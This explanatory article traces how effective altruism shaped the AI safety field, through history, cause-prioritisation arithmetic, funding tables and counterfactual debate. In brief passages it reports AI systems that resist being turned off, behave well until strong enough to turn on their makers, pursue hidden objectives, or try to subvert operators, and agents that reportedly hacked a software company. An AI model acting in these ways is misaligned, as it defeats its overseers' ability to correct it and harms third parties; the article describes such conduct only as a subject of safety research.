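# Effective Altruism and AI Safety: How the Movement and the Cause Are Related

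## What is effective altruism, and how did it come to care about AI?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, and a set of ideas, that uses evidence and reason to find how to benefit others as much as possible. It developed in the late 2000s, mostly around Oxford and in the United States, and took its present name in 2011. Its members work mainly on global poverty, the treatment of farmed animals, and catastrophes that could threaten humanity, including those that advanced artificial intelligence might cause. EA-linked donors and organisations paid for much of the early work on AI safety, the research and policy meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Many people now use "EA" as shorthand for anyone who fears that AI could end in disaster, although that fear is much older than the movement.

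### From a drowning child to a movement

Effective altruism's philosophical starting point is a 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, available from Giving What We Can as *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*. The essay opens with nine million destitute refugees from East Bengal. Singer observed that Britain had given them £14.75 million, while its unrecoverable share of Concorde's development costs already exceeded £275 million. He argued that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in to save the child, because muddy clothes matter far less than a death. Singer then argued that it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, or whether other people could also help. If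 he is right, giving to famine relief is a duty for people who live comfortably, rather than charity.

That argument gives people a reason to donate but little help in choosing where. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld took up that question in 2007, when they left their jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do with the money they receive. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman explained in an October 2026 article in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, that earlier evaluators had looked at things like overheads and executive pay. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, whom Singer's essay had inspired, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. A sister project, 80,000 Hours, began in 2011 to advise people on choosing careers that do good.

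The two Oxford groups wanted to hire staff and needed an umbrella charity. In December 2011 seventeen people voted on its name. The ballot let them combine words such as "hardcore", "rational", "do-gooder" and "utilitarian", and they settled on the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill had expected the Centre to be a legal shell with no public presence. Three months after the vote, Jeff Kaufman, in *A Name for a Movement?*, was still unsure what to call the wider movement and listed "Smart Giving", "Optimal Philanthropy" and half a dozen other candidates. In February 2013 he added a note that the community seemed to have standardised on "Effective Altruism".

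The closest thing to an official definition came later, in MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019). It describes two projects: using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and using the findings to try to improve the world. As a first approximation, MacAskill takes "good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally. Unlike Singer, he does not include a duty to give. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent also wanted the definition to leave out any requirement of sacrifice. The definition doesn't list causes either, so whether money should go to malaria nets, animal welfare or AI research is a question to be settled by research. This leaves members free to change their minds about what matters most, and many did.

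### A worry older than the movement

The fear that machines might displace people goes back at least to Samuel Butler, who in 1863 urged the destruction of every machine before machines became our masters. He heads the timeline that Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of an AI-risk institute, compiled under his screen name: lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, also quotes Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that if we cannot interfere with a machine once we have started it, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire. A few years later the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design still better machines. The result would be an "intelligence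 explosion", and the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, Good (1966) wrote, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. (The proviso tends to fall off. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes the passage and stops just before it.)

Good proposed in 1970 that someone start an association to consider the matter, and he hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He first aimed to speed AI up, but he came to think that machines far more capable than people could be dangerous to them, and from 2005 the institute concentrated on that danger. Also in 2005, before GiveWell existed, the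 philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study threats to human survival. Muehlhauser traces many of the ideas that both men later developed to the extropians, an online mailing list that began in 1991.

### Scale, neglect and tractability

Most donors pick a cause first and then, perhaps, look for a good charity within it. Effective altruists try to compare the causes themselves, a practice they call cause prioritisation. They ask how much good it would do to solve a problem (scale), how little money and effort already goes into it (neglect), and how far extra resources would go towards solving it (tractability). Neglect matters because the first money into a field can usually buy its best opportunities. If lives are the measure, the estimates combine like this:

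lives saved per dollar = (deaths at stake × share of the problem that 1% more funding removes) ÷ cost of that 1%

Human extinction scores highly on scale almost by definition. It also looked neglected, because few scientists in the 2000s considered the chance that AI might cause it. A comparison with malaria shows how much the argument depends on the numbers.

| | Malaria | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
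| Deaths at stake | 600,000 a year | 80 million (a 1% chance of 8 billion) |
| Current funding per year | $3 billion | $100 million |
| Cost of 1% more funding | $30 million | $1 million |
| Share of the problem this removes | 1% | 0.01% |
| Expected lives saved | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost per expected life | $5,000 | $125 |

AI comes out forty times better, but every figure in the AI column is an assumption made for the sake of the arithmetic. The malaria totals are round numbers of roughly the right size. The $5,000 is an interpretation of MacAskill's remark to the political theorist Yascha Mounk, in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, that a donor can save a child's life for "a few thousand dollars".

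Because the terms are multiplied together, changing any one of them can reverse the ranking. If the chance of extinction is one in ten thousand rather than one in a hundred, the cost per expected life rises to $12,500, and saving a life from malaria costs less. The cost is also $12,500 if 1% more funding removes only a millionth of the risk, or if the world already spends $10 billion a year on the problem and 1% more funding removes no more of the risk than first assumed.

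Tractability is the hardest of these assumptions to defend. Researchers can compare villages with and without bed nets, but nobody can compare a world that spent an extra million dollars on AI safety with one that kept the money. MacAskill accepts that no randomised trial can reveal the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries, and partly for that reason he counts theoretical models and rigorous argument among EA's legitimate methods. Someone who trusts only measured results will keep funding bed nets. The extra million could also make things worse, for example by helping to build dangerous systems sooner. The share of the problem removed would then be negative, and the enormous scale that made the cause attractive would also make the damage enormous.

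### Longtermism and the rationalists

The table counts only people alive today. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority, so longtermists see the deaths of people alive today as a small part of what is at stake. Bostrom made an extreme version of this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), before the term was in use. He argued that very advanced technology could sustain an immense population of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay in developing it means lives that are never lived. He nevertheless concluded that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, should put safety ahead of speed, because delay would lose only a tiny fraction of that future while extinction would lose all of it.

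Suppose that a hundred people will live in the future for every person alive now, and that extinction would prevent all those lives. In the pessimistic case, where 1% more funding removes only a millionth of the risk, the cost per expected life then drops from $12,500 back to about $125. Assuming a larger future lowers it further, with no obvious place to stop. Many people feel that something has gone wrong by this point, because a minute change in probability, which nobody can check, now outweighs any number of children whom nets would save. A longtermist can reply that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not minute. That may be true, but then the argument no longer depends on the far future, because AI already came out ahead in the original table without it. Bostrom himself thought that utilitarians of a "person-affecting" kind, who judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, should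 accept a modified version of his conclusion.

Cause prioritisation gave effective altruists a reason to take extinction seriously, and longtermism made that reason much stronger for those who accepted it. Neither explains why AI in particular became such a high priority, since pandemics and nuclear war can also kill on a vast scale. Part of the explanation is effective altruists' ties to the rationalist community, which formed around Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong and has its physical centre in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members want to reason better, especially about probabilities, and had been arguing about superhuman AI for years. Some of them had even compared causes by the good they could do before the movement did. In January 2003 a contributor named Anand wrote a page titled "EffectiveAltruism" on the wiki of SL4, a futurist discussion group. The page compared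 a $1,000 gift to an AIDS foundation with work towards the Singularity, the hoped-for arrival of superhuman intelligence, and recommended the Singularity. Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruist" in 2007, though he has since declined credit for coining it.

The groups shared people as well as arguments. Ord, the co-founder of Giving What We Can, worked at Bostrom's institute. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who donates to some EA causes, gave a keynote at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013. When the Centre for Effective Altruism sought backing for its definition of effective altruism, Nate Soares of MIRI was among those who endorsed it, as was the Future of Life Institute, another organization concerned with catastrophic risk. According to The Standard, the two movements still overlap heavily in membership and ideas.

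Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press in 2014, brought the older worries together in a single academic work. Several of its themes have a longer history, as lukeprog shows. Bostrom discussed machines that seek self-preservation and resources whatever their final goal, and machines that behave well until they are strong enough to turn on their makers. A computer program in the 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1* did much the same. The book was new in that a philosopher at a leading university set out the case at length, for readers who would never have read the mailing lists.

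The largest of the three EA Global conferences in 2015 took place that summer in Mountain View, California. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were among the speakers, and a panel on existential risk from AI was one of the main events. In a talk that EA Global posted online, Bostrom returned to the subject of his 2003 paper, the opportunity cost of delayed technology (EA Global, 2015, *Nick Bostrom*). The programme also covered poverty and animal advocacy, but Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, left worried that existential risk was crowding out the fight against extreme poverty. Some critics later accused the movement's leaders of hiding how far their priorities had shifted.

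They were still working on the older causes. For 2016, MacAskill credits the EA community with providing bednets for 6.5 million children, sparing 360 million hens from cages, and giving "significant impetus" to technical AI safety as a mainstream part of machine learning research. He is a founder describing his own movement, and he gives no figure for the AI claim. Still, his list shows people working on all three causes under one name within five years of the vote in Oxford.

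### Three things that "EA" can mean

A claim such as "EA wants to regulate AI" is hard to assess because "EA" can refer to different things. MacAskill distinguishes EA as an intellectual project from EA as a practical one. To understand who influences AI companies and governments, it helps to divide the practical project further into people and institutions.

EA can mean the ideas that we should use evidence and reason to do the most good, that people far away have as much claim to help as people nearby, and that causes can be compared. People can hold all these ideas without having a particular view about AI or belonging to the movement. Musk called MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* a close match for his philosophy, but he has not joined the movement.

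EA can also mean a community, the people who call themselves effective altruists, attend the conferences or take the pledge. They do not all agree, even on basics. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 members, 56.5 per cent thought of effective altruism as a duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent as an opportunity. (The respondents chose themselves, so the figures are only suggestive.)

Effective altruism can also mean a network of funders and organisations. It includes GiveWell, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. A scientist can take a grant or a job from this network while rejecting the philosophy and avoiding the conferences. Ties to the network can also be personal. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company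 Anthropic, says that he is not part of EA, but his former roommate Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, also a co-founder of Anthropic. The marriage is good evidence that Amodei knows people at the centre of the network, but it reveals little about his beliefs.

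## How much of the AI safety field did effective altruism build?

Effective altruism's funding of AI safety is easier to measure than its influence on the field's people and ideas, because the large funders publish many of their grants. Estimating what the field would look like if the movement had never existed is harder still.

### The money

AI safety started with very little money. MIRI depended on a small group of private donors, especially the investor Peter Thiel. In 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, and the next year Open Philanthropy began a grant programme on risks from AI. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that it had granted $330 million by 2023. The second-largest funder for much of this time was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Jaan Tallinn set up in 2019 to give away part of his fortune.

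| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving, AI safety | SFF, all causes |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $46 million | $33 million |
| 2024 | $168 million | $41 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $35 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) | $64 million |

The SFF column comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list of the field's funders. Coefficient Giving's figures from 2024 onwards come from its own *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and its 2023 figure comes from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. This change of source accounts for part of the jump between 2023 and 2024. The *Overview* has only $63.6 million for 2024, because it relies on Coefficient's public database, which is incomplete, and uses a narrower definition of safety. The later growth is real. In August 2026 alone Coefficient committed $352 million,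 slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Adding its figures for 2024 and 2025 to Campos and Schiff's total gives roughly $850 million up to the end of 2025, and Coefficient expects to commit more than that in 2026.

SFF has organised about $216 million in gifts since it began, most of it for AI. AI's share was about two thirds in 2024, according to the *Overview*, and 86 per cent in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. SFF was a source of money independent of Moskovitz until 2026, when he joined Tallinn as a funder and supplied $29 million of the main round's $63 million.

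A third large funder, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had given about $32 million to AI safety by August. The fund ended when FTX went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of later grants had to give the money back.

The philanthropic funders on Manifund's list gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025. Manifund attributes $409 million of that, or about 72%, to Coefficient. This is a little more than Coefficient's own figure because Manifund counts everything in two of Coefficient's funds. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million.

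Figures for government spending are harder to find. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million (about $127 million) for a taskforce on the most capable AI models, but didn't make clear over how many years. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $10 million a year on safety research in 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. A few years ago, the *Overview* estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller firm together spent $32 million a year on safety, by multiplying the size of their safety teams by a typical salary and doubling the result for overheads. They must spend far more now. The table assumes that Britain spent its whole £100 million in 2025, that the Science Foundation spent another $10 million, and that company spending has grown tenfold.

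| What the total includes | Total, 2025 | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic funders | $566 million | 72% |
| Philanthropic funders and governments | $703 million | 58% |
| Philanthropic funders, governments and companies | $1,023 million | 40% |

On these assumptions, Coefficient supplied more than half of the money from outside the companies, and Coefficient and SFF together supplied 63 per cent. Counting spending by other governments would lower that figure, as would a broader definition of safety, since university researchers do a great deal of work on making AI systems robust and transparent without having extinction in mind. The *Overview* cites a rough estimate that academia contributes about as much as effective altruism does, even after a heavy discount for loosely relevant work.

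When one funder dominates a field, its mistakes also affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving says that it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, account for "a concentrated share" of safety philanthropy. It admits that it was slow to act on its view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable. In the meantime, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which a former BlackRock portfolio manager had started in 2023, funded some of that research.

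### The people

AI safety had about 400 full-time-equivalent workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. Almost half of those in 2025 worked on policy and other non-technical subjects. The count is based on a list of known organisations, and readers pointed out some that it had missed, so the true number is higher.

It is hard to find a reliable figure for how many people in AI safety consider themselves effective altruists. The best-documented surveys ask instead what led people into the field. Open Philanthropy ran one in 2020 and another in 2023, each with a few hundred respondents at most, including employees of AI companies, staff of safety organisations and promising early-career people. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, written by a member of Coefficient's staff, concludes from these surveys and other evidence that earlier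 programmes had large and predictable effects on who works in the field today.

That may well be right, but the samples can't show what proportion of the field came through effective altruism. In 2020 Open Philanthropy sent most of its invitations to people its staff or advisers already knew. An engineer who became interested in safety while working at Google and had no contact with the movement was much less likely to be invited. The surveys were also a funder's attempt to find out whether its own grants had worked.

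The evidence about routes into the field is better. A student can join a university safety group, train with BlueDot Impact, spend six months with a mentor on the MATS programme, and then find a job through 80,000 Hours. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* shows that Coefficient helps fund each step, and 80,000 Hours discloses in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that Coefficient is its primary funder. University groups are cheap and can attract many students, but 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* warns that they collapse easily without strong organisers.

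People can follow that route without becoming effective altruists, and the movement's leaders seem content with that. In the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, they strongly agreed that safety work should include many people who are "not into EA", and that top universities should have separate groups for AI safety and effective altruism. Senior people in the field are still closer to the movement. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, whose wife attended, said the Centre for Effective Altruism ran a small summit for leaders in existential risk in 2026.

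### Four organisations and their founders

Effective altruism gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley money but not much else. Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, founded it in 2016 with other academics. Good Ventures gave it $5,555,550 over five years on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, and the two later added more than $12 million. CHAI's researchers study machines that learn what people want by watching what they do. They showed, for example, that a machine unsure of human preferences has a reason to let people switch it off, because it can learn about those preferences from their decision to do so. Russell was already a well-known professor, so he could probably have raised at least some of the money elsewhere.

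The Alignment Research Center had fewer obvious alternatives. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, where he had led safety work, to found it and do theoretical research with no product attached. SFF gave it $2.179 million in 2022, according to an earlier edition of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, and Open Philanthropy supported it too. The centre's evaluations team, which tested whether new models could do dangerous things, received $325,000 from SFF in 2023 and then became a separate organisation, METR. METR accepts free use of the companies' models but not their money. Even so, it announced $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

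Redwood Research has the closest ties to the movement of the four. Its founder, Buck Shlegeris, was a software engineer at PayPal when he attended EA Global in 2015. Redwood is best known for "AI control", the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its operators. SFF gave Redwood $1.274 million in 2022, and in 2026 Coefficient's grantmakers recommended giving Redwood more than $70 million over two years. Also in 2026, Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face.

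The Center for AI Safety, another Open Philanthropy grantee, had its greatest influence with a one-sentence statement, published in 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the top AI companies signed it, as did hundreds of professors, most of whom presumably had no connection to effective altruism.

Not all founders who took money from the movement's donors accept its label. Anthropic took early money from Moskovitz, and while Dario Amodei keeps his distance from the movement, his co-founder Ben Mann wrote a 2019 blog post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Even Tuna, who gives away more money in this field than almost anyone, prefers to stress "the ideas over the label", she told Forbes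 India in *Change agents*.

Coefficient now seeks out founders instead of waiting for them to apply. In 2026 it approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, to start Resolution, an alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved that grant twelve days after the first conversation.

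### The ideas

Effective altruism deserves less credit for the field's ideas than for its institutions. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, both older than the movement's name, shaped much of the vocabulary that researchers still use. Campos and Schiff mention the terms "alignment" and "corrigibility". A corrigible machine lets people correct it or turn it off.

The same authors credit a newer group from effective altruism with the turn towards experiments after 2015. They include Christiano, Karnofsky and Amodei in this group, although Amodei would object to being included. Amodei and Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which helped to bring the subject into mainstream academic research. Work on foundations and strategy fell from 67 per cent of the milestones listed in *A genealogy of AI safety* for 2005–2013 to 6 per cent of those for 2024–2026. Technical safety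 research now makes up about 60 per cent.

Many AI researchers share the concern without having learned the older arguments for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources and avoid being turned off. This idea is central to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's case. Most of these experts must have become concerned in some other way, perhaps by watching the technology improve.

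### Would it have happened anyway?

Effective altruists judge a grant by its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff give the example of Alice, who receives a grant for research that ten other teams are also doing. One of those teams would probably have found her results soon anyway, so the grant achieved far less than her publications suggest.

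In 2026, members of the Effective Altruism Forum argued over whether much of AI safety is in Alice's position. The journalist who had worried in 2015 that AI was crowding out work on poverty had just conceded that the people he met at the conference were right to take AI seriously. A sceptic replied that being right about the technology didn't necessarily mean they had changed its course. The sceptic argued that *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already made everyone familiar with dangerous machines, and, admittedly as an outsider, could name no breakthrough from MIRI in 25 years or from Redwood in five. The sceptic also argued that companies would have paid for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, because their customers don't want a black box.

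Some defenders answered that interpretability works. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. The sceptic thought the set-up was artificial and compared it to killing cancer cells in a petri dish. Either way, the experiment doesn't show who would have developed the tools if effective altruists had not.

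Another defender made a more relevant comparison. If customers were the main reason for interpretability research, all the big developers should do a fair amount of it. A citation count instead put Anthropic and Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI far ahead of everyone else, which is close to how an independent website ranks them on safety. The person who made the count admitted it was crude, and the leading companies may just have larger research departments. Still, a company's own concern about safety can explain a gap that large more easily than customer demand can. The citations don't show how much of that concern came from effective altruism.

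A third defender pointed to better-staffed government institutes, independent evaluators and training programmes, and to the many people who took lower pay to work in them. Critics replied that these are steps towards safety and may not have reduced the risk at all. Nobody can observe catastrophes that didn't happen, so the two sides are unlikely to agree soon.

The sceptic's argument is much stronger for some kinds of work than for others. A company has reason to pay for research that makes its models follow instructions, because people will buy a model that does. It has little reason to pay an outsider who might report that the model is dangerous, and METR would refuse the money anyway. Governments can pay for such testing, and Britain now does, but the Alignment Research Center's evaluators began work before the British taskforce existed. Philanthropy probably made the most difference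 in work that nobody stood to profit from and that it funded years before governments did.

### Did the worriers start the race?

Early concern about AI safety may also have sped up the development of AI. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to Thiel, who became the company's first investor. DeepMind was the first company with the stated aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most of what people can. Musk, whose fear of AI was already well known, then helped to found OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind, and Amodei and Christiano were at the founding dinner. In a 2021 interview, Alexander Berger, now Coefficient's chief executive, relayed the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of EA concern about AI had been to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and to speed up progress. Berger did not endorse this view,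 but he thought the movement had not grappled with it enough. Yudkowsky holds that the launch of OpenAI wrecked humanity's chances of survival.

The DeepMind story doesn't work as a charge against effective altruism in particular, because the company started in 2010, a year before the movement had a name, and Yudkowsky and Thiel belonged to the older circle around MIRI. The charge fits OpenAI better, which Open Philanthropy later gave $30 million. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised that money elsewhere, and that OpenAI and Anthropic worry more about risk than a company like Meta does.

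The first of those replies is awkward because if other investors would have built AGI companies anyway, perhaps other people would have built the safety field anyway. Effective altruists who take credit for the research because they came early should accept some blame for the race on the same grounds. The sceptic on the forum can't say both that the movement changed nothing and that it started the race.

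A middle position is that founding a company depends more on chance than research does. In 2010 few investors would have backed a start-up that promised AGI, so one introduction could matter a lot. Once large models were selling, dozens of firms had reasons to study how to steer them. If that is right, early concern about AI may have started the AI race some years sooner while adding less to safety than its supporters believe. But Google and others had plenty of money and talent of their own, and no one knows how many years the difference would be.

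Safety research can also speed up AI development directly. OpenAI researchers, including Christiano, developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, because they wanted models to do what people intend. The method also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and it is now an ordinary part of machine learning. Career advice may have had a similar effect. A commenter on *EA meta funding landscape report* suspects that 80,000 Hours did more than any other organisation to send people with EA ideas into jobs making AI more capable, but offers no count. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, closed one of its main programmes partly because it could not tell whether it was helping to speed up AI.

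### A smaller share of a larger field

Effective altruism has never been this large a part of its other causes. A commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* pointed out that the movement spent about $400 million on global health and development in 2021, while the world spent nearly $70 billion on development assistance for health alone. That is less than 1 per cent, compared with more than half of the outside money in AI safety. Another commenter attributed the difference to the fact that global health and animal welfare existed before the movement, while AI safety "grew up inside EA".

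Its position began to change in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Britain's taskforce hired staff, the US government funded safety research, and companies attracted researchers with salaries charities could not match. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a fund of just over $10 million for outside research. Tallinn and three foundations, including the Packard Foundation, contributed to it, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. *A genealogy of AI safety* now puts Anthropic, rather than any charity or university, at the centre of the field's network.

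Some effective altruists welcomed the chance to step back. In March 2023 Berger asked MacAskill and several others to consider whether the movement should recruit people to particular causes rather than to effective altruism as a whole. The group met only twice, according to *Update on cause area focus working group*.

Manifund projects that Coefficient's share of philanthropic money will fall from 72 per cent in 2025 to about 54 per cent in 2026, even though its giving will more than double. The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects it to give $250 million, but by 1 November it had not published a list of its AI grants. Coefficient is also relying less on the couple behind Good Ventures. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from other donors across all its causes, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the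 CEO*. Much of the next money may come from people who own shares in AI companies, and they cannot easily give it away until those companies go public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) traces the next wave of funding to two stock-market listings.

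## Do you have to be an effective altruist to want to prevent an AI catastrophe?

No. Effective altruism is a way of deciding which goals to pursue, and preventing an AI catastrophe is one goal a person might choose that way. People can also want to prevent a catastrophe for reasons unrelated to effective altruism, and an effective altruist can decide that something else matters more.

A mother who thinks that AI might kill her children has reason enough to want safer AI. Effective altruism counts everyone's wellbeing equally, but she doesn't have to believe that a stranger's child matters as much as her own, or compare AI with other problems, such as malaria, before she acts. The same is true of a patriot who fears for his country, or a religious believer who holds that people have no right to gamble with God's creation.

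Effective altruists may have good reasons to work on something other than AI safety. One who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in ten thousand should probably fund malaria nets instead. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher may still doubt that anybody knows how to reduce it. Another may put farmed animals first because there are so many of them.

In practice effective altruists have spread themselves across these causes. In 2021 alone they probably spent more on global health than Open Philanthropy granted for AI safety in all the years up to 2023. The EA Survey, which the research group Rethink Priorities runs, asks members directly how they rank causes. In 2019 more respondents put global poverty first than any other single cause, although the most involved members leaned towards AI and other long-term risks. AI has become more prominent since. The organisers of a later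 conference in Boston told one applicant that they expected only about 10 per cent of those attending to focus on global health. (That may understate the interest, because people who work on global health have plenty of other conferences to go to.)

### The argument without longtermism

Some of the movement's own writers have argued that people can worry about AI risk without having any view on how much future generations count. In April 2022, shortly before MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) complained in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that effective altruists kept introducing AI risk by talking about our descendants in the year 30,000. He cited a forecast by Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. For anyone under about fifty, he wrote, this means that "unaligned AI might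 kill you and everyone you know".

Alexander also thought that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists seldom disagree about what to do. To find a case where they would, he had to invent a choice between certainly lifting a billion people out of poverty and having a 1 per cent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only people alive now, while a longtermist would strongly prefer the chance to prevent the war. But nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, so Alexander doubted that real donors face choices like this.

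People who care only about their own survival have good reason to want governments to deal with the risk from AI, but little reason to devote their careers to it. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, that the whole safety field removes a tenth of that risk, and that one researcher does a ten-thousandth of the field's work. Her career then lowers the risk by one in a million. That saves 8,000 lives in expectation, which is an excellent result for an altruist. But it does almost nothing for her own safety, since an American's chance of dying on the roads is more than a hundred times larger every year.

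### What should a government pay?

Governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths. Take an illustrative country of 330 million people, about the size of the United States, that can cut its risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points:

330,000,000 people × 0.001 = 330,000 expected lives

330,000 lives × $10 million = $3.3 trillion

Economists get figures like $10 million from what people will pay, or accept, for small changes in risk. If workers demand an extra $1,000 to take a one-in-10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them together demand $10 million, and on average one dies. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million. The calculation leaves out foreigners and everyone not yet born, so a government can accept it without being longtermist or even impartial.

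In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2024) make a more cautious calculation for the United States, considering nuclear war, pandemics and AI together over a decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. With a world population of just under nine billion, an American's chance of dying in one is at least five in nine.

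| | Illustrative country | Shulman and Thornley |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Share of people who would die | all | 5/9 |
| Expected lives saved | 330,000 | 181,500 |
| Value of each life | $10 million | $7 million |
| Total value | $3.3 trillion | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | not discounted | $646 billion |

Shulman and Thornley estimate that a decade of precautions would cost less than $400 billion. About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans alive in 2025, and that share alone would be worth $517 billion. They actually think the precautions would cut the risk by about 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a higher value for each life and a lower discount rate, the benefits come to more than twenty times the cost.

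Sceptics can accept the arithmetic here and still reject the conclusion, because they doubt that anyone can cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the illustrative country's risk of extinction is 1 per cent, its government has to remove a tenth of that risk to achieve that cut. If the risk is 0.01 per cent, removing all of it is worth $330 billion, and removing a hundredth of it is worth $3.3 billion.

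Shulman and Thornley take their probabilities mainly from Toby Ord, who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Ord gets this by multiplying a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by a 20 per cent chance that it ends in disaster, and both numbers are his own judgements. In a 2022 survey, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. But Shulman and Thornley admit that researchers' answers to an earlier survey varied implausibly with the wording of the questions.

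Their case for tractability is weaker. They ask the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours and claim that their precautions would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. For pandemics, they can also draw on a historical record, which doesn't exist for AI. A pandemic as bad as COVID-19 happens roughly once a century, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year.

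AI safety research is cheap. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, and by their valuation, that spending is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about one in 65,000. Slowing AI down could cost far more once lost income and delayed medicines are added to public spending. If a slowdown cost Americans $300 billion (a figure chosen only for illustration), it would have to cut the risk by roughly one in 2,000 to be worthwhile. Someone can therefore consistently support the research and oppose the slowdown.

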